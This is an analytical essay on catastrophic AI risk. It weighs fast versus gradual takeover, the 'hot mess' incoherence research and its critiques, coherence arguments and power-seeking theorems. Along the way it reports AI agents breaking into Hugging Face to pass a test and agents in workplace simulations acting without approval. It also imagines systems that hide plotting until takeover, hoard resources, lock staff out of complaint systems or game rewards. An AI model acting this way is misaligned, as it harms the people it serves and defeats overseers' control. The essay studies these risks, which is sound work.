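| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Replacement of people in work and government | No final event needed |

A catastrophe called "gradual" can still end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as smaller disruptions that build up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Writers also define "fast" differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a takeoff lasting months as fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate.

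Even a gradual catastrophe may not feel slow. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano said that the period when people could still have done something might seem brief to an onlooker, with a robot takeover following perhaps a year or so later. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman doubted that the in-between stage would last. He expected that people would repair the damage if they had AI systems they could trust, and would soon lose everything else if they had lost the power to make repairs.

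People trying to prevent a catastrophe have to act before recovery becomes impossible, and that point may come before any obvious harm. With Slammer or Knight Capital, it made sense to measure response time from the first harmful action. The system Yudkowsky describes would have practically won before it took one. Gradual disempowerment may never involve a distinct harmful action, only a long series of legal and profitable decisions.

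Christiano gave an example of such a deadline on the podcast AXRP (2021). Once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they may not be able to reverse the decision. The AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world by then, and could prevent a reversal they didn't want.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sets an even earlier deadline. Gardels quotes him in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* on a hard-to-perceive threshold, the point at which people have less time left before losing control of AI than they need to work out how to control it. If loss of control is six years away and a solution will take ten, people have already passed the threshold, though they could still gain time by slowing AI development. Russell says that most people he talks to think the threshold is in the past. This is only their opinion,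 because nobody can measure either period.

### Warning signs

Before a fast takeoff, AI systems would be doing most of the work of improving themselves, and each improvement would arrive sooner than the last. Today's steady exponential growth fits both Bostrom's forecast and a slower one. A doubling time that fell from months to weeks would be much stronger evidence for his. But if the change came from a single discovery, people might not see the intermediate steps.

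Yudkowsky predicts that people will see AI systems plotting, and that the visible plotting will then stop. Developers would be tempted to conclude that their latest training had worked. The agents that broke into Hugging Face don't fit the hidden stage well, since they discussed the attack openly with one another and were trying to pass a test rather than take over anything. The incident is weak evidence about whether a more capable system would hide a much larger project.

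Christiano expects that if misaligned AI is a real danger, researchers will probably get clear experimental evidence in advance. They may not see misbehaviour grow steadily worse, though. A system caught fooling a simple test might learn to behave, or it might learn to cheat only when nobody can catch it, and Christiano doesn't know which it would learn. Developers could also miss the warning if they are good at stopping small failures, because the next failure anyone notices could be too large to stop.

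The break-ins of 2026 look like the medium-sized warnings that Christiano feared might never come. In response, companies changed their procedures and members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which is still not law. Russell says the head of one AI company doubts that governments will intervene effectively until there is a Chernobyl-scale disaster, and regards such a disaster as the best case.

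Gardels treats the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that the loss of control has begun. That goes too far, because OpenAI eventually shut the agents down and nothing suggests that the agents could have prevented the shutdown. The incident better fits Russell's own description, which has no sharp transition.

To address accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh wants bodies in different sectors to share data and watch for harms that reinforce one another, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The break-in is weak evidence here because it shows only that one company recovered from one attack, and a society in long-term decline could also recover from many attacks before one it couldn't survive.

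Gradual disempowerment would show up in different measures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. They would also track whether laws become too complex for people to follow. The hacking incidents have almost no bearing on these measures, which could worsen even in years when no AI system broke into anything. Jedlička would add signs of resistance, such as strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt training data. All three forms of resistance have already happened, but on too small a scale to halt the spread of AI.

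Some of the figures would be ambiguous even with good data. If AI makes more of a company's decisions, it may be helping the managers get what they want, or it may be replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how to tell these apart as an open problem, along with how to find the point beyond which people could no longer regain their influence.

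## Whether failures will be incoherent or purposeful

Yudkowsky's scenario needs a system that keeps one goal for years and never reveals it. People are rarely that single-minded. If very capable AI systems are as muddled as people, they could still do great harm, but the harm would be less likely to be planned.

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that AI failures are likely to be incoherent. His "hot mess theory of intelligence" holds that the smarter something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal.

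Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey, whose design Hägele and colleagues later described. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. No one did both rankings or knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and institutions alike, the more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it.

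This is weak evidence about AI because it rests on eleven people's opinions, and they agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. The question about coherence also combined whether an entity has one well-defined goal with whether it undermines itself, as a commenter pointed out on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a forum critique of the later research. A thermostat has one goal, while a large company has hundreds but may pursue them all quite well. Another commenter observed that a young civilisation of orcas would be much safer next to a nematode worm than next to humans, even if the worm is more coherent.

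### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, set out to replace opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the mean squared distance between the individual answers and their average. Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error across all the questions in a test.

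Suppose the correct answer is 0.

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 or −3, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 or 4, equally often | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.03 or −0.03, equally often | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1 |

If the correct answer is 0, a model that always answers 3 has the same total error as one that alternates between 3 and −3, but the first model's error is entirely consistent, while the second's is entirely inconsistent.

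Multiple-choice answers aren't numbers, so Hägele and colleagues used a version of the same split that works on probabilities. For programming tasks, they scored each automatic test of the model's code as 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. If a test passes in a share p of the attempts, the error is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, so for code it is roughly the chance that another attempt would pass a test the model had failed.

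### What the experiments found

The research dates from the summer of 2025, so its "frontier" models are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The size comparisons used Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, which are downloadable model families that come in several sizes. The tests were GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (500 real software problems) and a set of questions about matters such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, these were usually three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples.

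The most robust result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. But models also reason longer about harder questions, so the team compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were much less consistent. The same was true of SWE-bench attempts that took more actions.

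Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This may be because a model with more room to reason can go back and correct itself.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors were more consistent on easy MMLU questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest group, where the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar trend on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 didn't.

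Another experiment used tiny models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team trained them to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional valley, then let them take 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the bottom, and bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

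The team also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, as expected in theory. If variance initially caused half the error, averaging 32 answers would cut its share to about 3%. This works for exam questions, but not for an agent ordering saline for a hospital, which can't place 32 orders and then average them.

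### From exam errors to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues cautiously suggest that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

That conclusion holds only if longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors, this pattern persists in far more capable systems, and inconsistent errors are a sign that the system isn't making them in pursuit of a goal. The evidence for each of these conditions is weaker than for the one before it.

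### Reasoning length

Longer reasoning correlated with more inconsistent errors in nearly all the tests, but the cause is unclear. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions could be the cause. A short argument may make only one or two of a question's four answer choices look plausible, while a longer argument could be made for any of them. Answers reached through longer reasoning would then vary more, whichever model produced them.

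Correlations with reasoning length have misled people elsewhere. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values bias their estimates, found that longer reasoning was associated with less bias in most models. But models also tended to reason longer when their first estimate was on the side they disfavoured, which could explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias.

There is better evidence that agents wander off course. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs across 11 model families and found that randomness in how models pick their words made agents drift away from strategies that work. The drift built up over the run and didn't come from a single early mistake. This fits Hägele and colleagues' explanation that variance accumulates over a long task unless something corrects it.

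Bias also accumulates, which weakens this explanation. Suppose each step of a task adds a random error with a variance of 1 and a steady push of 0.1 in one direction. After n steps, the variance is n and the bias² is 0.01n². Error-incoherence is 91% after ten steps, 50% after 100 and 9% after 1,000. In this simple model, even a weak pull towards the wrong goal eventually matters more than the noise. The experiments found the opposite trend, so the simple model doesn't describe those tasks. But the tasks gave the AI models little reason to err in any particular direction, and an agent with an unwanted goal would have such a reason.

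### Capability

RobertM argues that the paper's abstract overstated the results on model size. In most of the experiments, larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' errors, or about equally consistent. As Gemma 3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

A more basic problem is that the measure is a share of the model's error, so it doesn't show how often or how badly the model errs. The model that answers 0.03 or −0.03 in the table is nearly right every time and still scores 1. RobertM makes the same point with a model whose variance is a thousandth and whose bias is a millionth, and notes that a rock would count as extremely coherent.

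The measure can therefore rise even as a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model is wrong on half its attempts and 40% of its error is inconsistent, while a large model is wrong on a tenth of its attempts and 80% of its error is inconsistent. The large model has twice the error-incoherence but less than half as much inconsistent error.

Something like this seems to have happened in the real data. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found that the original paper's measure for multiple-choice questions counts all of a question's error as variance whenever the model's most common answer is correct. They scored made-up answer counts with the original paper's code.

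| Nine attempts at a question with three options | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four correct, the rest split three and two between the wrong options | 0.997 |
| Three on each option | 0.940 |
| One correct, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score, higher than one that answers at random. This is reasonable by the paper's definition, since the one mistake was a slip, but few people would call that model a hot mess.

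Graham and colleagues then used the paper's data to measure inconsistency in four other ways, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families. The same was true on GPQA. So larger models contradicted themselves less often, even where a larger share of their remaining errors were inconsistent.

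This criticism is less of a problem for the result about reasoning length. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest, and the measure's quirk tends to lower the score when accuracy falls. The quirk would therefore probably have hidden that trend rather than produced it.

The tiny models are also hard to interpret. RobertM objects that the smallest ones missed the bottom of the valley because they weren't able to follow the path, which doesn't show what a more capable system would aim for. David Johnston replies that the experiment is some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good at reaching it. It's very weak evidence, though. The models always took the step they rated most probable, so the variance came from different starting points and not from repeated attempts at the same task. They also had only one target to learn, and their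 training data pointed at it correctly.

Hägele and colleagues have a more general reason to expect incoherence. A language model moves from state to state as it produces text, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems that work this way steadily pursue a fixed goal. RobertM had Claude Opus 4.5 respond to this argument, and it gave a good answer. Only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems produce grammatical English either, but language models do because developers train them to.

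Developers are also training models to work towards one result for longer. Companies compete on how long a task their agents can complete, and one commenter found it absurd to expect growing incoherence under that competition. An agent that forgets the purpose of its work after an hour won't finish a week-long project, so customers will buy a different agent.

This is a strong reason to expect capable agents to be coherent within a task, but a weaker reason to expect a single goal behind everything they do. People take up new projects that have nothing to do with their old ones, and an agent could finish each task it is given without caring about anything beyond that task. The next section discusses the coherence theorems, which concern whether there are deeper reasons for a capable system to behave as if it had a single consistent goal.

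### Inconsistent runs and consistent goals

Error-incoherence is calculated by comparing separate runs, so even if it did rise with capability, an agent could still pursue a goal steadily within each run. Suppose a hospital runs its ordering agent ten times from the same records. In one run the agent spends the night buying up saline, in another it buys up gloves, and in a third it locks the nurses out of the complaints system. The error-incoherence is high because the runs have little in common, but the agent follows a plan in each one.

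An error can be consistent without serving a goal. Knight Capital's router would have made the same mistake every time because the old code on the eighth server always worked the same way.

| | Same failure in every run | Different failure in each run |
|---|---|---|
| The run serves a goal | The agent always hides shortages | The agent hoards saline in one run and gloves in another |
| The run serves no goal | Knight's router keeps trading | The agent places random wrong orders |

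The comparison with industrial accidents doesn't fit the measure very well, because many of those accidents involve parts that behave predictably but combine badly, especially in tightly coupled systems. An operator distracted by French poetry is a different problem, because the operator's own behavior is unpredictable.

Johnston offers a partial defence. An AI system with strong general abilities and the wrong goal would act competently in almost any situation and fail the same way each time, like the game-playing agent that was trained to collect a coin but competently went elsewhere. A system that picked a new goal every day would undo its own work. So inconsistent failures are some evidence that a system is not competently pursuing a stable wrong goal.

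That seems right for tasks that would reveal a wrong goal. But a system with the goal of taking over the world would have no reason to get a chemistry question wrong, and its occasional mistakes would look like any other system's. RobertM says the paper comes close to ruling out such systems by assumption, since one that only pretended to be friendly would appear friendly and "incoherent" as long as people were measuring it.

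The measure can also make deliberate variation look like incoherence. As another commenter pointed out, the best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a good opponent is to choose at random, so a perfect player would look incoherent. Graham and colleagues add that a coherent model can give conflicting answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. Hägele and colleagues include a question about being disconnected on which Sonnet 4 switched sides in nearly every attempt. They chose the question for its unusually high variance, and the switching might reflect confusion, ambiguity or indifference.

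The paper itself contains a strong reason not to dismiss purposeful failure. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

bias_mesa is the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and bias_spec is the gap between what its training rewarded and what the developers wanted. The variance and bias_mesa should shrink as models become more capable, but bias_spec won't, because getting better at earning a reward doesn't bring a model closer to a goal the reward left out. When developers reward the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect bias_spec to dominate.

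The tests couldn't detect a gap between what a model is rewarded for and what people want, because the right answer to an exam question closely matches what the examiner wants. Such gaps are common outside exams. The hospital's agent was rewarded for low recorded shortages, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score. In both cases, a more capable model would fail more consistently.

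The experiments support the fairly modest claim that when mid-2025 models got long, well-specified tasks wrong, another attempt often went differently. That makes incoherent accidents a serious possibility on long tasks, but it has little bearing on how likely purposeful failures are.

### The reply and the new wording

Hägele's team replied under RobertM's post and accepted part of the criticism. They conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, because it also suggests making few errors, or making errors that fit together within a single run, and they had studied neither. They said "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. They also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

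The team then revised the paper and its blog post, renaming the measure "error incoherence" in the post and much of the paper. They narrowed a heading's claim that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" so that it covers only errors. In the blog post, they changed their description of the results from "evidence" about future failures to "a piece of evidence", and added a paragraph on the limits of the method, which needs a known right answer and so reveals little about open-ended or hidden goals.

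The paper's vocabulary changed more than its conclusions. Its abstract still suggests a future in which AI systems sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Its advice to worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly specified goals is sounder, because it doesn't depend on capable systems being incoherent.

### Three explanations for one bad action

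Another reader proposed splitting incoherence by its cause, with a test for each.

| What went wrong | Hospital example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model lost track of something it had read | At midnight it read that the dialysis unit must never run out, and by 4 a.m. it cancels the unit's order | Repeat the information just before the decision |
| The model never looked | It cancels the order without opening the file that explains it | Prompt it to gather information first |
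| The model weighed things wrongly | It has read the file and cancels the order anyway to save money | Neither of the other tests changes the outcome |

The reader expects lost information to cause most of the incoherence on long tasks, and mistakes in weighing considerations to be the rarest cause. Nobody seems to have tested this guess on the paper's data. It would be worth testing because reminders and checklists, which could help with lost information, are much cheaper than retraining a model's values.

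But these three problems don't necessarily make a model inconsistent. A model that never checks will fail in much the same way every time, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in its four attacks on the same company. It was much less likely to go ahead when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so its failure to check was probably a large part of the problem. Mythos 5 persisted despite fairly clear evidence, which looks more like a failure to weigh the evidence correctly. The tests would be useful for both consistent and inconsistent failures.

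### Newer models

Graham and colleagues come closest to repeating the research on newer models. They asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, 175 short questions 20 times each, such as whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. They chose clear questions with high stakes or an obvious good answer, so that ambiguity and indifference couldn't easily explain a contradiction. Another AI model sorted the answers into incompatible positions.

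The models held an average of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means that they never contradicted themselves. All 20 of a model's answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of questions, depending on the model. Graham and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the models are coherent, because they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions. The test also included no long tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence.

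Models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, in order to study misalignment, did badly on the same test. One that had been trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was, and it gave about 2.4 different positions per question across the whole test. One of its answers stated a goal of "maximum power and influence", and another stated a goal of making the world a better place. Mixing ordinary examples into the training restored consistency in the models where the researchers tried it. Experiments on models this inconsistent may therefore overstate or understate what a coherent misaligned system would do.

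Other recent work suggests that some mistakes become more consistent with scale. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) studied questions on which the most common of a model's 20 answers was wrong. The wrong answers tended to be the same, more so in larger models and in models built for reasoning. Reasoning also didn't reliably correct errors. When the small model Qwen3-8B started with a wrong answer, it reasoned its way back to the same one 26% of the time on one test and 62% on another. The study excluded questions that a model usually gets right, so inconsistent errors could still make up a growing share of the mistakes on those questions.

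How consistently agents fail depends heavily on the task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran an agent built on a Claude Sonnet model five times on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 12 tasks every time and another 12 only some of the time. It never passed the other 63, which account for about nine in ten of its failed runs.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) found a different balance with a stronger agent and easier work. It put agents into simulated workplaces for a day, where the hard part was knowing what to promise, decide or share. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, passed 84% of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 50% in all three. About half of its failed runs were on tasks that it passed in another run.

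Comparisons like these need a measure that doesn't change with accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes dividing an agent's variation by the maximum possible at its level of accuracy. By that measure, an agent that passes the same half of its tasks every time is perfectly consistent, and one that passes every task half the time is perfectly inconsistent. Error-incoherence, by contrast, can rise just because a model improves. Scored as pass or fail, Mythos 5's 80% rate of severe harm in Anthropic's simulation gives an error-incoherence of 0.2. The newer models did the same kind of harm less often, and their 30% rate gives 0.7.

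The workplace failures also tended in one direction. It was hard to predict which run would fail, but when one did, the agent had often overstepped its authority. In one task, the agent ran a television schedule and had to get the sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a new slot. It waited for approval in one run and made the offer without it in the other two. Across all the models that Barres and colleagues tested, agents passed about 93% of the checks on technical work but only 61% of those on discretion and fairness. Giving them more time to reason cut their failures to act by 30%, but their failures to hold back by only 10%.

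## Whether a highly capable system need act on the world at all

An agent with circular preferences can lose money without anyone cheating it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. If they started with an apple, they would pay a cent to swap it for a quince, another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to get the apple back. They would then have the same apple and three cents less, and would willingly make the same trades again.

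This is the simplest of the coherence arguments, which concern the cost of inconsistent preferences. They conclude that an agent can avoid all such losses only by acting as if it maximised expected utility. Such an agent gives every possible outcome o a number u(o), its utility, and chooses the action a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action.

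Suppose the hospital's ordering agent can buy from a supplier that always delivers 100 boxes of gloves, or from one that delivers 300 boxes half the time and none otherwise. If utility is the number of boxes, the unreliable supplier is better, with an expected utility of 150 against 100. If 100 boxes are enough to keep every ward open, so that 100 boxes have a utility of 1 and 300 have a utility of 1.2, the reliable supplier is better, with an expected utility of 1 against 0.6. Both choices are coherent, because expected utility theory requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but doesn't specify its goal.

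Some people go further and argue that a very capable AI would find and fix its own inconsistencies and so become a maximiser, which could do enormous harm if its goals were slightly wrong. If that were right, a capable system would be unlikely to fail by doing nothing, because a maximiser can nearly always do a little more towards its goals.

### The robot that only twitches

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that a robot that does nothing but twitch is also a perfect utility maximiser. A utility function can assign 1 to the complete history of the world that the robot's twitching produces and 0 to every other history. Under that function, twitching yields the highest possible utility. Nobody can drain the robot's money through circular trades either, since it never trades.

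The same construction works for any behaviour, so you can't predict anything about what a system will do from knowing only that it maximises expected utility for some utility function. The robot could even be intelligent, in the sense of containing an excellent model of the world, without that model ever affecting its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but the coherence arguments were supposed to work without relying on any facts about people, including what they would build.

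People care about whole histories and not only about the state of the world at the end, so assigning utility to histories is less of a cheat than it may seem. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip.

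A robot with the goal of twitching *as much as possible* would be much more worrying. Unlike Shah's robot, it would have reason to stockpile spare parts and guard its power supply, because a breakdown would stop the twitching.

### Pressure towards goals about outcomes

Grace accepts that coherence doesn't rule out twitching, but thinks this matters less than it seems, because coherence could still make twitching much less likely. Also, inventing a utility function that fits a creature's behaviour doesn't show that the creature is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences it actually has.

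Two parked cars can behave identically for different reasons. The couple in one is enjoying the view, while the couple in the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea, and will probably drive off once the argument is over. Similarly, a robot might twitch because its preferences conflict, and would stop twitching if it resolved the conflict.

Grace also describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. Some utility function fits these choices, but if the assistant just wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards.

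Self-correction, correction by its makers, or the loss of customers to a more coherent rival could push such an assistant towards coherence. Grace guesses that the corrected version would usually resemble the original with less waste. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on twelve than come to want one exact sequence of trades. An agent that wastes less also pursues its existing goals more effectively.

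Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still fail simple tests of it. According to AI Impacts, an agent would reform itself only if it could detect the inconsistency, stood to lose enough to bother, treated the loss as a reason to change, and could alter its own preferences. A hospital agent that nobody ever offers a circular trade could keep circular preferences indefinitely.

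An agent's attempt to make its preferences consistent can also fail. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent tries to fix this circle by rating oranges the same as pears, but its preferences are still circular.

The same essay describes an option between maximising and inaction, in which a system pushes towards a goal without maximising anything. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge list of rules such as "if in the hallway, go north". It wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy, and nothing would push it to become more consistent. Grace suspects that many customers would prefer such a system, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen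 ways.

Another reply to Shah is that calling something a maximiser is useful only when it helps predict what the thing will do. A one-line program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the robot's behaviour perfectly. A program that modelled the entire universe and worked out which movement led to the favoured history would be vastly longer and no more accurate. With a chess program, however, it is far easier to assume that it will try to win than to work through its code by hand. On this view, the robot is a poor counterexample because there is no reason to call it a maximiser, and systems that are usefully described as maximisers will tend to seek resources and protect themselves.

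Shah answers that the easiest way to predict something depends partly on what the observer doesn't know about it. Many people find it easiest to treat their laptop as if it were trying to do something, but that doesn't mean laptops might take over. More importantly, the replies assume a system that already cares about outcomes. Shah thinks people will probably build such systems, but coherence arguments only describe how those systems should choose and don't show that a capable system must care about outcomes.

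Shah is right about the logic, but for today's agents, training supplies the missing premise. Developers reward agents for results, so an agent that merely twitched would get no reward. This is the best reason to expect capable agents to act on the world, and it doesn't depend on a theorem about rationality.

### Why staying on is useful for most goals

Once an agent does care about outcomes, instrumental convergence becomes relevant. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) argued that some things help with almost any goal. An agent has to keep existing to fetch coffee or cure cancer, and it will do better at either with more money, information and computing power. If someone changes its goal, the original goal will probably not be achieved. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many or all of these things are forms of power.

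*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this mathematically. In a toy example that captures the main idea, an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. It stays in its final state forever and collects that state's reward, so only the final state matters to its choice.

If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. With n final states available to an agent that stays on, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 99% for 99 states.

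The rewards don't have to be drawn independently. Suppose switching off has a reward of 10 and the other three states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, so the agent should switch off. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the four states. Six give the 10 to switching off, and the other 18 favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

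They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, with later rewards discounted by γ. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't affect it. For a very farsighted agent in the toy example, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2 and being on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

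Even in this theory, power isn't always worth seeking. In one of the paper's examples, the path with more power is best for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. But the result about survival covers many environments. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, including ways unrelated to the game's usual score.

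But an agent can stay on without doing anything. Turner and colleagues point out that their result implies only that a robot is unlikely to stand forever in any *particular* spot, so it could still stand forever in some other spot. If the three final states in the toy example are three corners of an empty room, the agent will probably stay on, walk to a corner and remain there. The theorem is therefore evidence against voluntary shutdown but very weak evidence against idleness.

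Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that farsighted agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense. They acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, that trained systems rarely behave optimally, and that real agents can't see everything that matters. Later theorems drop the assumption of optimal behaviour, provided that training could just as easily have aimed the system at other goals.

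### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad distinguishes three easily confused claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue so much of it that humanity will permanently lose control if they succeed. Money would help nearly everyone, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues' theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent can do both without disempowering anyone.

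Another objection is that the result depends on how many states each option contains. Designers could replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. The same mathematics that predicted the agent would avoid being shut off would then predict that it would withdraw from the world. In the toy example, five dream states would make Dreamland the best choice with probability 5/8.

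Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then the danger has an easy fix. They can reply that a clever agent would see all the dream states are much alike, but then the number of states never reliably predicted what agents will do.

The second reply is the sensible one, and it considerably weakens the argument from counting states. A megabyte of memory can be in about 2^8,000,000 states, so anyone who only counts states could wrongly conclude that an agent would rather rearrange its own memory than run a hospital. Counting is useful only after deciding which differences the agent cares about, and that requires knowing something about its goals.

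Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on other ways of assigning those rewards to outcomes. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 isn't just lucky that the two values aren't swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit one. If a system has learned its values from reasonably good training, it may never have been likely to end up with most of the rearrangements.

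*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the argument, also argues that these models describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. The 2026 version supports this with a small test. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave good moral reasons.

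That test shows that the model understands the moral problem, but not that this understanding would control its actions. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway.

### What a random goal would imply

Tarsney's paper is a partial reply to sceptics such as Thorstad. It defines a randomly generated goal as one drawn without favouring any outcome over another and without ruling out any goal except total indifference. An agent with such a goal is more likely than not to choose a strictly larger set of options if it can do so without giving anything up. With a little idealisation, this applies to survival, because an agent that stays alive can always do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened after its death. The agent may even accept some risk to itself to gain more options.

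But often we can't say which of two positions has more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each action for two agents that rate every outcome as either 0 or 1.

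| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with any outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Satisfied with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst case, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best case. Without knowing which kind is more common, you can't predict what a randomly chosen agent would choose. Tarsney shows that every complete ranking of positions by power has this problem.

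The problem mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive to both kinds of agent. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life. The argument is therefore strongest for the very capable systems Yudkowsky describes and weak for a hospital's ordering agent.

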